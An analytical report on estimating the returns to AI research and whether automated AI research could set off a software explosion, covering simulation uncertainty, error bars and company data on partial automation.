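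Tadepalli combines the four rates into one figure, 0.92, which gives his central r of 1.07. He gives the first rate half the weight because it measures what determines how many AI researchers can run on a fixed stock of chips. The others get a sixth each. Weighting all four equally would give a combined rate of 0.79 and an r of 0.92. Dropping the lowest rate and keeping the relative weights of the rest would give an r of 1.26. His reasons for the weights are sensible, but equal weights would also be defensible, and they would put r below one.

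The growth of research labour matters as much. Tadepalli's range for it is 0.64 to 1.15 log points a year. With efficiency growth held at 0.92, r is 1.44 at the low end of that range and 0.80 at the high end. He gets the high end by counting the compute used for experiments as part of research input. He chose the low end to make the range symmetrical, rather than by measuring it.

The staff figures and efficiency rates also cover different periods. The staff figures mostly start in late 2022. The first efficiency rate covers April 2024 to November 2025, and the other three cover roughly the decade from 2012. Dividing the earlier efficiency growth by the later staff growth would give too low an r if research labour grew more slowly in the earlier period.

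### Who counts as a researcher

The calculation uses only the growth rate of research labour, not its level, so missing half the researchers in a field does not affect r if the missing half grows as fast as the rest. Chan and colleagues point out that leaving people out of a count, or wrongly including them, matters when their number grows at a different rate.

Historical estimates of r often fall on both sides of one, partly because they depend on how broadly research input is measured. Erdil and colleagues note that when a field is new, narrow measures of input can grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. A narrow measure therefore tends to give a lower r. For a chess engine, a narrow measure might count only the few people who work on the best engines, while a broad one might count everyone in the world who writes game-playing programs.

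For AI, the choice of which staff to count can matter more than anything in Tadepalli's range. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown by about 0.86 log points a year, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by about 0.21 log points (23 per cent) a year. With Tadepalli's efficiency rate of 0.92, the sector-wide figure would give an r of 4.4.

The right way to count research effort depends on where the improvements came from. Ho and Whitfill note that the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, relies on residual connections, an idea inspired largely by computer vision. Counting only language-processing papers leaves out the people who developed that idea, and counting only staff at AI companies leaves out the academics whose work those companies use.

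They expect that including academia would raise r, because its number of researchers and its compute have probably grown more slowly than the companies'. But they also say that ideas from outside the companies may be much less useful, because those ideas may not work at the scale of the largest models. In that case, counting only the companies is more accurate, and r is lower.

Head counts also treat every researcher as equally good. Eth and Davidson mention that the average quality of researchers may have changed over the years the data cover. If the field's rapid growth brought in less able people, its real research input has grown more slowly than the number of names on papers, and r is higher than estimates based on head counts.

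### Compute that grew alongside the workforce

The number of chips researchers could use grew along with the number of researchers. Estimating r from the number of researchers alone attributes to them gains that the extra chips made possible, which makes r too high for a world with fixed compute. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, and suggests that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms.

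Ho and Whitfill tried to account for compute as well as staff, using figures for OpenAI since late 2022. Compute spending grew by 1.3 log points a year and staff by 0.85. They gave compute a weight of about two-thirds, their estimate of its share of research spending, so combined input grew by about 1.15. Training efficiency grew by about 1.1. Dividing efficiency growth by input growth gives returns to research, r, of 0.96, whereas dividing by staff growth alone would have given 1.29.

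A second, much larger correction applies if compute stops growing. Only the labour third of research input can then rise, so the outcome depends on whether a third of r exceeds one. Ho and Whitfill conclude that this puts all their estimates below one. Computer vision drops from 1.26 to 0.42 and language models from 1.89 to 0.63. Only the top of the language-model range, 3.21, stays above the threshold, at 1.07.

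That correction assumes an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of exactly one. Whitfill and Wu give two conflicting estimates of this elasticity. Under one, the long-run threshold would instead stay at r = 1, and under the other, no positive r would reach the threshold.

Eth and Davidson make a milder adjustment, halving their range from 1–4 to 0.5–2. They reason that experiments take less compute as software becomes more efficient, and that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. Their estimate would be lower if progress needs large experiments, and higher if better prompts and tools could improve AI a great deal.

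Modellers can include the effect of fixed compute in r or in the threshold, but doing both counts it twice. Similar estimates can therefore mean different things. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 already allows for scarce compute, so the threshold stays at one and the estimate is above it. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.26 for computer vision does not allow for scarce compute, and it implies a slowdown once their own correction is applied.

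### Improvements that only work at scale

Some software improvements, of which the Transformer is the best known, save a lot of compute in a large model and very little in a small one. To measure how common this is, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the differences to the largest models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which 2,700-fold came from changes that depend on scale. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves a gain of about 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 0.09 log points a year, which Tadepalli uses as his lowest rate.

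An r of 0.10 would rule out a software explosion, but it is probably too low. With a fixed but enormous stock of chips, AI researchers could keep looking for improvements that work at that scale, and would lose only those that depend on models continuing to grow. The figure is therefore better read as a lower limit, though Eth and Davidson suspect the lost improvements may be a large part of the total, because each new scale may have offered easy discoveries that nobody could look for before. Counting the whole 6,930-fold gain gives 0.80 log points a year and, with Tadepalli's staff growth, an r of 0.93.

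### Training a model or running it

The simple feedback model depends on how quickly the compute needed to run AI systems falls, but most estimates measure training efficiency instead. The figures for computer vision and language models measure the compute needed for training, and Epoch AI notes that its reinforcement-learning data measure how many examples a system needs in order to learn.

The effect of training efficiency on research labour depends on m, the percentage by which research effort rises when software improves by 1 per cent. An explosion requires m times r to exceed one. This means m must be above 0.87 if r is 1.15, the value from language-model training in Tadepalli's example, but only above 0.53 if r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's value.

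Nobody has measured m for training efficiency. Chan and colleagues think it could be above one, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Ho and Whitfill see a possible effect in the opposite direction, because software measured by its intelligence would plausibly have grown much more slowly than effective compute has, which would make r lower.

Estimates based on running costs can overstate r, because prices fall for reasons other than better software. The price of reaching a given level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Taken at face value, those rates would put r between 2.6 and 7.9. But Tadepalli points out that they include the effects of cheaper hardware, changes in companies' pricing, and extra training, such as training a large model and using it to teach a small one. Such methods cut running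 costs about tenfold for every 10 to 100 times more training compute, and developers with a fixed stock of chips could not keep increasing training compute that way.

Tadepalli's preferred rate, 1.17 log points a year, excludes the effect of cheaper hardware. That adjustment alone would not remove the savings from extra training, so the rate may still be somewhat high. It also comes from a small set of open models, which anyone can download, whereas the companies closest to automating their research keep their best models private.

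### What the measures leave out

Most estimates of r cover only pretraining and leave out later gains from fine-tuning, better prompts and tools, and more efficient ways of running a finished model. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved efficiency more than fivefold on particular tasks. These gains multiply with those from pretraining, so Eth and Davidson think including them could as much as double r. They allow for up to another doubling from new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure.

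Either doubling would move most estimates that are near one clearly above it. But a one-time fivefold gain raises the level of software without changing its long-run growth rate. To double r, improvements made after pretraining would have to keep coming as fast as improvements in pretraining.

Ho and Whitfill assume that software has improved at a constant rate, though they consider the evidence for this quite weak. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress. If research input did not speed up to match, r is higher than their estimate.

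Tadepalli instead estimates a separate return for capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. He starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or 1.93 log points a year. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. To turn longer tasks into a share of research work, he uses the time skilled people needed for 96 of METR's test tasks. Those times suggest that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that previously only people could do. After adjusting for how easily one research task can replace another, he gets a return to capability of 3.45, with a 95 per cent range of 0.60 to 8.22.

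This estimate is also fragile. The 60 per cent figure depends on the 15 test tasks that took people longer than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, and assuming that research tasks cannot replace one another at all, lowers the return to about 0.54.

In Tadepalli's model, the lower of the returns to capability and efficiency decides the long-run outcome. Efficiency has the lower central estimate, so even a high return to capability would not settle whether progress explodes. Eth and Davidson treat gains in capability as a reason to multiply r by up to two. An AI system that learns to do new research tasks every few months is therefore strong evidence for an explosion in their framework, but in Tadepalli's it leaves r at 1.07, which is within the margin of error of every efficiency measurement that reports a margin.

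## How estimation error produces opposite forecasts

A point forecast runs the model once, using the best estimate of r. When that estimate is close to one, a small error can reverse the result. With β at one and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the modelled software level becomes infinite after 11 years if r is 1.05 but never does if r is 0.95. Errors of that size are easy to make. Tadepalli's efficiency return of 1.07 drops to 0.97 if research labour grew by 0.95 log points a year instead of 0.86, and his range for labour growth includes even higher values.

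Forecasters can instead run the model with many plausible values of r and report how often each outcome occurs. A small change in the best estimate then shifts the probability of each outcome only slightly, provided the range of values is as wide as the evidence warrants.

Tadepalli's model predicts an explosion when every input is at its central value, because the lower of his two returns is then 1.07. When he varies all the inputs at once, the median of that return is 0.99, so progress slows in slightly more than half of the runs.

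### Six inputs and 200,000 draws

Like Davidson and Houlden, Tadepalli ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values for six inputs 200,000 times.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency (log points a year) | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| Growth in research labour (log points a year) | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| Growth in METR's time horizon (log points a year) | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 |
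| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 46% | 31% to 71% |
| Share of the remaining human work that AI takes over when the time horizon doubles | 60% | 30% to 73% |
| Elasticity of substitution between research tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

The efficiency return depends on the first two inputs, and the capability return depends on every input except the first. An explosion occurs only if both returns exceed one.

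| Return | Median | Middle 95% of draws | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49 per cent of draws. Only capability did in 37 per cent, only efficiency did in 7 per cent, and neither did in another 7 per cent.

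The median capability return across draws is 2.01, far below the 3.45 from a single run at the central values. The central values for task substitution and for the work taken over per doubling lie towards the top of their ranges, and each of these inputs is below its central value in almost three-quarters of draws.

The share of explosions depends on such choices. If the capability condition had held in every draw, the share would have been 56 per cent, and a headline would have called an explosion "more likely than not". Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is a share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. He says that even if the model is taken literally, the data are too noisy to support a precise probability, especially as they describe past AI development rather than current development. More draws would not correct for what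 the model leaves out, such as the chips needed for experiments.

### Which measurement would help most

To find out which input matters most, Tadepalli scored each draw as one if it led to an explosion and zero otherwise. The variance of that score measures how uncertain the outcome is, and it is almost as large as it can be because 49 per cent of draws led to an explosion. He then calculated the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the exact value of one input while the others stayed uncertain. Statisticians call this share a first-order Sobol index.

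Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty. Learning the growth rate of research labour would remove 11 per cent, and learning any one of the other four inputs would remove at most 2 per cent. Learning all five inputs other than efficiency progress would remove 24 per cent. Removing the remaining 31 per cent would require knowing efficiency progress and the other inputs together, because the same rate of efficiency progress can imply returns above one when research labour grows slowly and below one when it grows fast.

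Tadepalli also sorted the draws by their rate of efficiency progress. None of the slowest fifth led to an explosion, but 85 per cent of the fastest fifth did. In the fastest fifth, efficiency grows by at least 1.29 log points a year, more than the highest labour growth he allows, so the efficiency condition always holds and only the capability condition can fail. In the slowest fifth, efficiency grows by less than about 0.66 log points a year, close to the lowest labour growth he allows, so the efficiency condition almost always fails.

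A better measurement would settle much less if it confirmed the central estimate. If efficiency were known to grow by exactly 0.92 log points a year, the efficiency return would exceed one only when research labour grew more slowly than that, which happens in about 62 per cent of the simulated range. The share of explosions would be lower, because the capability condition can also fail.

### What a ten per cent error does

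A log-normal distribution, the bell curve applied to the logarithm of r, shows how the width of the error bars affects a forecast. The calculations here are this report's own. The chance that r exceeds one is:

P(r > 1) = Φ(ln m / s)

Here m is the median of r, s is the standard deviation of its logarithm (the "spread") and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Tadepalli's interval for the efficiency return, 0.45 to 2.52, corresponds to a spread of about 0.44. With a median of 1.07, the formula gives 56 per cent, the same as his simulation. The table shows how the result changes when the median moves 10 per cent in either direction.

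| Spread | Median 0.96 | Median 1.07 | Median 1.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 47% | 56% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 63% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 75% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 91% | over 99% |

With the spread of 0.44, a 10 per cent error in the median changes the chance of exceeding one by less than ten percentage points. Analysts with medians of 0.96 and 1.18 would both have to say that the question is open. With a spread of 0.1, they would put the chance at 35 and 95 per cent respectively. A point forecast has a spread of zero, so the chance jumps from 0 to 100 per cent as the median crosses one.

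Analysts using the same evidence can easily differ by that much. Tadepalli's four efficiency measurements can give an r of 0.92 or 1.26, depending on how they are weighted. With a spread of 0.44, the chance that r exceeds one is 42 per cent for the lower estimate and 70 per cent for the higher. An analyst who assumed a spread of 0.1 would get 20 per cent and 99 per cent.

Published estimates of r already support confident but opposite forecasts if a reader relies on just one and takes its error bars at face value. The computer chess estimate of 0.83 implies about a 13 per cent chance that r exceeds one, while Ho and Whitfill's language-model estimate of 1.89 implies about a 97 per cent chance. Neither set of error bars reflects the possibility that its field is a poor guide to automated AI research.

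### Why the error bars are too narrow

Even Tadepalli's wide distribution doesn't account for how much his four measurements of efficiency progress differ, from 0.09 to 1.17 log points a year. To set the spread, he averaged the four sources' own margins of error, which gives 0.40. Those margins reflect only each source's uncertainty about its own figure. The lowest measurement came without a margin, so he used the one from language-model training.

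He could instead have assumed that only one of the four measurements is right and used his weights as their probabilities. By this report's arithmetic, the middle 95 per cent of efficiency returns would then run from about 0.07 to 3.1. The chance of exceeding one would hardly change, at about 57 per cent, because his distribution was already wide and centred near the threshold. But there would be a one-in-six chance that r is around 0.1, and progress would then slow sharply after full automation. His simulation almost never produces such a low value.

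Davidson and Houlden's simulation has a similar problem with another input, the distance to the limits of software. To estimate it, they asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain. In a comment on the study, one of the two researchers agreed that this distance is much more uncertain than the simulated range, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

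Tadepalli also draws his inputs independently, reasoning that they come from unrelated data. Some errors could still affect several inputs at once. For example, research labour growth and the time horizon both describe the years since late 2022 or 2023, which may not be typical.

### How much evidence a confident forecast needs

The log-normal formula gives 90 per cent confidence that r is above one only if the logarithm of the median is at least 1.28 times the spread. At a median of 1.07, the spread can be no more than 0.053.

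Averaging independent measurements reduces the spread in proportion to the square root of their number, so narrowing it from 0.44 to 0.053 would take about 70 times as much independent information as there is now. The amount needed depends heavily on the true value of r.

| Median of r | Spread needed for 90% confidence | Information needed, compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.008 | about 3,200 times |
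| 1.07 | 0.05 | about 70 times |
| 1.4 | 0.26 | about 3 times |
| 1.76 or more | 0.44 | no more than now |

If the median estimate of returns to research is 1.4, a few good new studies might be enough to establish with 90 per cent confidence whether returns exceed one. If the median is 1.07, that confidence is out of reach in practice, because returns of 1.07 and 1 correspond to halving times for compute of 9.0 and 9.7 months, which are less than three weeks apart.

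Repeating the existing kinds of study would not supply the information either, because they share many errors. If every study counts only company staff when it should also count academics, a hundred studies will have the same bias as one. With a median estimate of 1.07, a shared error with a spread of 0.1 would rule out 90 per cent confidence that returns exceed one, however many studies researchers ran. In Tadepalli's ranges, the uncertainty about research labour alone has a spread of about 0.17.

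One could also wait for the loop to start and measure its acceleration directly. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work out how long that would take under very favourable conditions in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments and each multiplies the software level by the same factor. If r is above one, they arrive more often as software improves, and if r is exactly one, they arrive at a steady average rate. The observer sees every improvement, knows the starting rate, and has to decide whether r is one or 1.39 with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way.

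If each improvement adds 1 per cent to the software level, the observer needs 130 improvements, which take 6.6 months in total on average and leave about ten months before the asymptote. If each improvement doubles the software level, the observer needs only nine, but they take 17 months in total on average and leave less than two months.

The closer r is to one, the longer it takes to distinguish from one. Li and colleagues show that the number of improvements needed is roughly proportional to the acceleration per improvement raised to the power of minus two-thirds. At r = 1.07, with β near one, their formula implies about 25 doublings, a roughly 30-million-fold improvement in software that would take more than five years.

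Estimation error also affects how large a precaution needs to be. Tadepalli suggests that a policymaker could prevent an explosion by slowing efficiency progress, and calculates that cutting the efficiency return by about 6 per cent would be enough at his central estimate. That cut would lower the median to one, so the true return would still be above one in about half of the draws. Reducing that to one draw in ten would take a cut of about 47 per cent.

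### Averages that are infinite

Running a whole distribution through the model makes the results hard to summarise, because the average, which is the natural summary, is usually infinite in a model with an asymptote.

Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.9, 1 or 1.1, β is 1, and software takes 4.5 months to double the first time. After three years, software has improved 93-fold, 256-fold or about 2,100-fold. The average is about 800, more than three times the middle value, because the fastest path contributes most of the total. If we add a one-in-a-million chance that r is 1.4, the three-year average becomes infinite, because software on that path reaches infinity after 19 months. The average would be infinite whatever happened on the other paths, so it contains no information about them.

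Li and colleagues point out that taking logarithms does not solve the problem, because any chance of an explosion before a given date makes the average logarithm of the software level at that date infinite too. With a log-normal distribution for r, this happens immediately, because every positive value of r has some probability. By this report's arithmetic, the average software level in one of their examples is already infinite a day after full automation, because of values of r near 200 whose probability is below one in 10⁵⁰. A simulation would in practice never draw such a value, so its average would depend on the number of draws and the length of the simulated period.

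The average time until the asymptote can be infinite even when draws with r at or below one, which never reach an asymptote, are left out. For the remaining draws, the waiting time is 1/(ε · g₀), which becomes very long when r is just above one. Li and colleagues prove that the average over these draws is infinite if r has some probability of lying arbitrarily close to one. For large t, the chance of waiting longer than t falls only in proportion to 1/t. In their example, each tenfold extension of the cut-off date adds about 20 months to the average, without limit.

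This problem comes from estimation error. Li and colleagues also calculate the waiting time when r is known to be 1.39 and only the arrival of improvements is random. If each improvement doubles the software level, the average wait is 19 months, and 90 per cent of waits are between 10 and 32 months. Their model always explodes if r is above one and never does otherwise, so chance affects only the timing.

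### Summaries that still work

Quantiles, such as the median, don't have this problem. If the starting growth rate and β are the same, a higher r means a higher software level at any fixed date, so the median r gives the median software level. Infinity is the highest possible outcome, and the median doesn't depend on how far above it the highest outcomes are.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a log-normal r whose 90 per cent interval is 0.727 to 2.094, an estimate they take from Chan and colleagues. The chance that r exceeds one is 74 per cent. In draws where r exceeds one, the median time to the asymptote is 17.3 months, but 15 per cent take longer than five years and 7 per cent take longer than ten. They call these numbers illustrations and not forecasts. When the draws that never explode are included, the median rises to about 27 months, and there is no explosion at the 80th percentile.

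The table below is this report's own calculation, using a median r of 1.07, a spread of 0.44, a β of one and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. It covers only efficiency returns, so it assumes that the capability condition holds.

| Percentile | r | Software after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.61 | 4.7 times the start | 12 times | 24 times |
| 25th | 0.80 | 5.3 times | 18 times | 49 times |
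| 50th | 1.07 | 6.9 times | 64 times | about 900 times |
| 75th | 1.44 | 16 times | past the asymptote | past the asymptote |
| 90th | 1.88 | past the asymptote | past the asymptote | past the asymptote |

Entries marked "past the asymptote" mean "faster than the model can describe", because the equation has broken down at that point. The lower half of the table is still informative. The 25 per cent chance that software improves less than 50-fold in three years does not depend on the upper tail.

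The chance of reaching a given level by a given date is just as well behaved, and it avoids dividing outcomes at r = 1. Davidson and Houlden report their results in this form. Under the assumptions of the table, the chance that r exceeds one is 56 per cent, but the chance that software improves a thousandfold within five years is about 64 per cent. The second figure is higher because a loop with r between about 0.91 and one also improves software that much in five years, even though it is slowing down.

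## What AI companies' data say about the loop today

Most forecasts of a software explosion start when AI takes over all AI research. No company has reached that point, but AI already does part of the work, so a weaker version of the loop is running now.

### The condition under partial automation

Suppose a 1 per cent rise in the software level A raises research input by f per cent, while the human staff and the stock of chips stay constant. This f is the same quantity as m in the bottleneck models, except that AI now does only part of the research. It is 1 in the simple model of full automation and lower today. Those models need r to exceed 1/m for an explosion, so progress now sustains its own acceleration only if:

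f > 1/r

For progress to become explosive at r = 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate, f must reach about 93 per cent of its fully automated value. The threshold is 79 per cent at r = 1.26, Ho and Whitfill's figure for computer vision, and 53 per cent at r = 1.89, their figure for language models. At the chess estimate of r = 0.83, f would have to reach 120 per cent, so even full automation would not be enough.

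An error in r therefore changes when the crossing happens as well as the outcome. If f were 0.2 today and rose by 0.2 a year, it would pass 0.53 after 20 months, 0.79 after three years and 0.93 after three years and eight months.

The share of code that AI writes and f can move in opposite directions, so the share alone doesn't determine f. Suppose coding used to take half the time of a research project and AI now does all of it, at a speed that rises in step with A. If AI codes as fast as people did, f is 0.5. If it codes ten times as fast, coding takes only an eleventh of the shortened project's time, and f is 0.09. Once coding takes almost no time, f rises again only if AI takes on other parts of the work.

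### A loop in three measurable parts

The most direct attempt to measure today's loop comes from nine economists. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress shows "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. This requires neither full automation nor a path to infinity. They break the loop into three effects and multiply them:

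(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

The return to research is r. The other two effects multiply to give f, so the condition is again r·f > 1. I will call r·f the strength of the loop.

The returns to research, r, are assumed to be one. Each year, the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen to about a third of its previous level, while company staff and the compute for experiments have each roughly tripled. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI compiles from dozens of benchmarks. Each 2.7-fold increase in training compute has come with a gain of about 6.5 points on the index, and better software is assumed to have the same effect as more compute.

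They have almost no evidence on the remaining quantity, how much research effort rises with capability, so they solve for the value that would sustain the loop. Each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would need to get at least 15 per cent more research done with the newer model.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, in practice, each extra point a model scores raises output by 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain in output, which is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough for an explosion but appears to be strengthening.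 In a METR note, the two of them who work there call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The conclusion depends heavily on assuming r is one. Nine per cent a point corresponds to an f of about 0.56. The paper lists several estimates of how fast software efficiency grows, and dividing each by a yearly tripling of research effort gives a different hurdle.

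| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | f needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, frontier models | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All software | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| 10-fold | All software | 2.1 | 0.48 |

An f of 0.56 falls short in the first four rows and passes in the last.

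The 0.56 is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure very likely overstates the gain, and the figure describes only the output of staff, who are one input to research. In one estimate they cite, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. At that share, if labour and compute substitute for each other with an elasticity of one, making staff four times as productive raises total research effort by a factor of only 1.6. Then f is 0.19, and the loop falls short in every row.

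The 9 per cent figure could also be too low, because it is an average over 16 points and the latest points may be worth more than the first. If staff output doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, each of those last four would be worth 19 per cent, which is above the hurdle.

The paper also offers a way to test, without surveys, whether the loop can sustain itself. Older estimates suggest that one extra point on the ECI capability scale is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the same model. How much that adds to research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. If a point is worth 30 per cent more copies, that share must exceed half for the loop to sustain itself, while at 15 per cent it would have to exceed the whole budget, which is impossible. No company publishes the share, though OpenAI said in July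 2026 that the part of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

A loop that passed the test could still stall. If a model's training depends on two algorithms that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one, the compute needed for training can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while spending on human contributors kept producing gains for longer. The agents' results come from a single run.

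### What the company figures measure

Anthropic has published more about its internal use of AI than most companies, but none of its figures measures f.

| Anthropic figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over 80% of merged code, May 2026 | Which lines Claude wrote |
| 8 times as much merged code per engineer per day as in 2024 | Quantity of code |
| About 4 times the output, March 2026 | What 130 research staff believed they gained over having no AI |
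| 52-fold speed-up of a small training program, April 2026 | Skill at a task with a fixed goal and score |
| 26% of AI research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 | Work that needs only high-level human supervision |

The first four figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which qualifies most of them. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. The 52-fold speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left. It is more useful when compared with the speed-up of about threefold from a May 2025 model and the four to eight hours a skilled person needs to reach fourfold.

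Anthropic also tested research judgement, using 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. It showed Claude the work up to that point and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model or the person proposed the better next step. The judge preferred the model's step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Choosing moments when people went wrong biases the comparison in the model's favour, so the increase is more informative than either percentage. On 127 moments when the researcher had already chosen well, the judge preferred the models' step only about 20 per cent of the time.

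The 26 per cent figure comes closest to a measure of automation. Chan and colleagues report that it rose from 1 per cent between March and August 2026. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, according to its September post on the pace of AI development. Even an accurate share would not give f, because research may speed up very little if the remaining 74 per cent of the work limits its pace. Anthropic has already had this problem, with human review becoming the new bottleneck as engineers merged more code.

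Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had still needed a person to step in on more than half of the real research tasks of four to eight hours that they completed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam tracks how long an internal task OpenAI's systems can complete 80 per cent of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's time horizon had predicted.

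He blames the benchmarks, which favour tasks that a program can grade, and says METR acknowledges the gap. His critique uses little Anthropic data because he thinks Anthropic has released less detail than OpenAI.

If Naam is right, a one-point gain in ECI adds less to real research than benchmark scores suggest, and f is lower than a calibration in ECI points implies. But four months of data from one company are weak evidence of how f will change.

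### Faster progress from a loop below the threshold

AI can speed up progress a great deal without making the acceleration self-sustaining. Suppose growth in staff and chips adds n per cent a year to research input. AI adds a further f times the growth rate of software, g. On a steady path, software grows r times as fast as research input, so:

g = r · (n + f · g), which gives g = r · n / (1 − r·f)

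Without AI's contribution, g would be r · n, so the loop multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − r·f). Progress settles at twice its former pace when the loop strength, r·f, is 0.5, at five times when it is 0.8 and at ten times when it is 0.9. All of these loops are below the threshold of one, so progress would slow down if staff and chips stopped growing.

Anthropic's own test is whether AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. A lasting doubling would be serious, but it requires a feedback loop only half as strong as an explosion does. It could also come from a one-time productivity gain, which would be even weaker evidence about r, the returns to research.

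Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would require a productivity uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. If the observed uplift is fourfold, this implies that staff would have to work 40 times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the estimate but disputes it, guessing that a fivefold speed-up would be enough.

The disagreement is about how much research labour matters when chips are scarce. If the relation is a power law, a fourfold uplift would make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on the author's. An 80 per cent increase should be hard to miss, which is a reason to doubt the fourfold figure, the guess of five, or both.

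The newest evidence suggests that progress at Anthropic has sped up, mainly because of AI. It comes from a METR report on the company's internal data, quoted in the Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026). METR says it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of an acceleration in late 2025, and it guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check the calculation because METR measured capability with Anthropic's private index, the AECI.

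Even if METR's guess is right, the loop could still be below the threshold. A steady loop with a strength of only a third would be enough to make AI progress 1.5 times as fast.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure of strength corresponds to r·f, today's value is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop makes progress only 11 to 25 per cent faster. His range is far below the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, but it includes the 0.19 that results from counting staff as a third of research input. The treatment of compute could account for much of the gap between his range and 0.56.

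Naam's other reasons were that AI automates only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up, that progress needs exponentially more compute and money, and that no acceleration was visible yet. The METR report weakens the last reason. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support the point about rising costs. They fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their finding only shows that β is above zero, which every estimate of r already assumes. Naam calls for better data and says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

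### Why early data cannot show which side of one r is on

If a company fully automated its research tomorrow and β were one, each doubling of software would take about 7 per cent less time than the one before at r = 1.1, and about 7 per cent more at r = 0.9. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the next doubling would be nine or ten days shorter or longer. By comparison, the yearly efficiency gains that Cunningham and colleagues list, from 1.5-fold to tenfold, correspond to doubling times from 20.5 months down to 3.6.

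Comparing successive doublings measured in the same way would remove some of that uncertainty, but not the random error in each measurement. An observer who timed each doubling with a standard error of 20 per cent would need eight doublings before the trend in doubling times was two standard errors from zero. Those would take 29 months at r = 1.1 and 47 months at r = 0.9. With an error of 50 per cent, the observer would need fourteen doublings, by which time software would have improved 16,000-fold.

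Before full automation, it is harder to tell from the pace of progress whether r is above one, because staff, chips and f are all changing at once. A rising f speeds up progress whether r is 0.9 or 1.1. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd explains most of the apparent signs of acceleration he examines in other ways. One result on agentic tasks is a single data point, and might reflect an unusually large jump in training compute that developers can't repeat. Revenue at the leading companies seemed to be accelerating because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. Epoch AI dates the faster trend on the ECI to early 2024, about a year before Anthropic launched its coding agent, so coding agents can't have started it.

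Forecasters still respond strongly to small changes in such data. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the blogger thezvi describes how the AI Futures Project and the AI researcher Paul Christiano revised their forecasts after the METR report. He agrees with the direction of the revisions but asks whether people should be so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's graph, since past observations are noisy and slight differences in acceleration greatly change the forecast dates.

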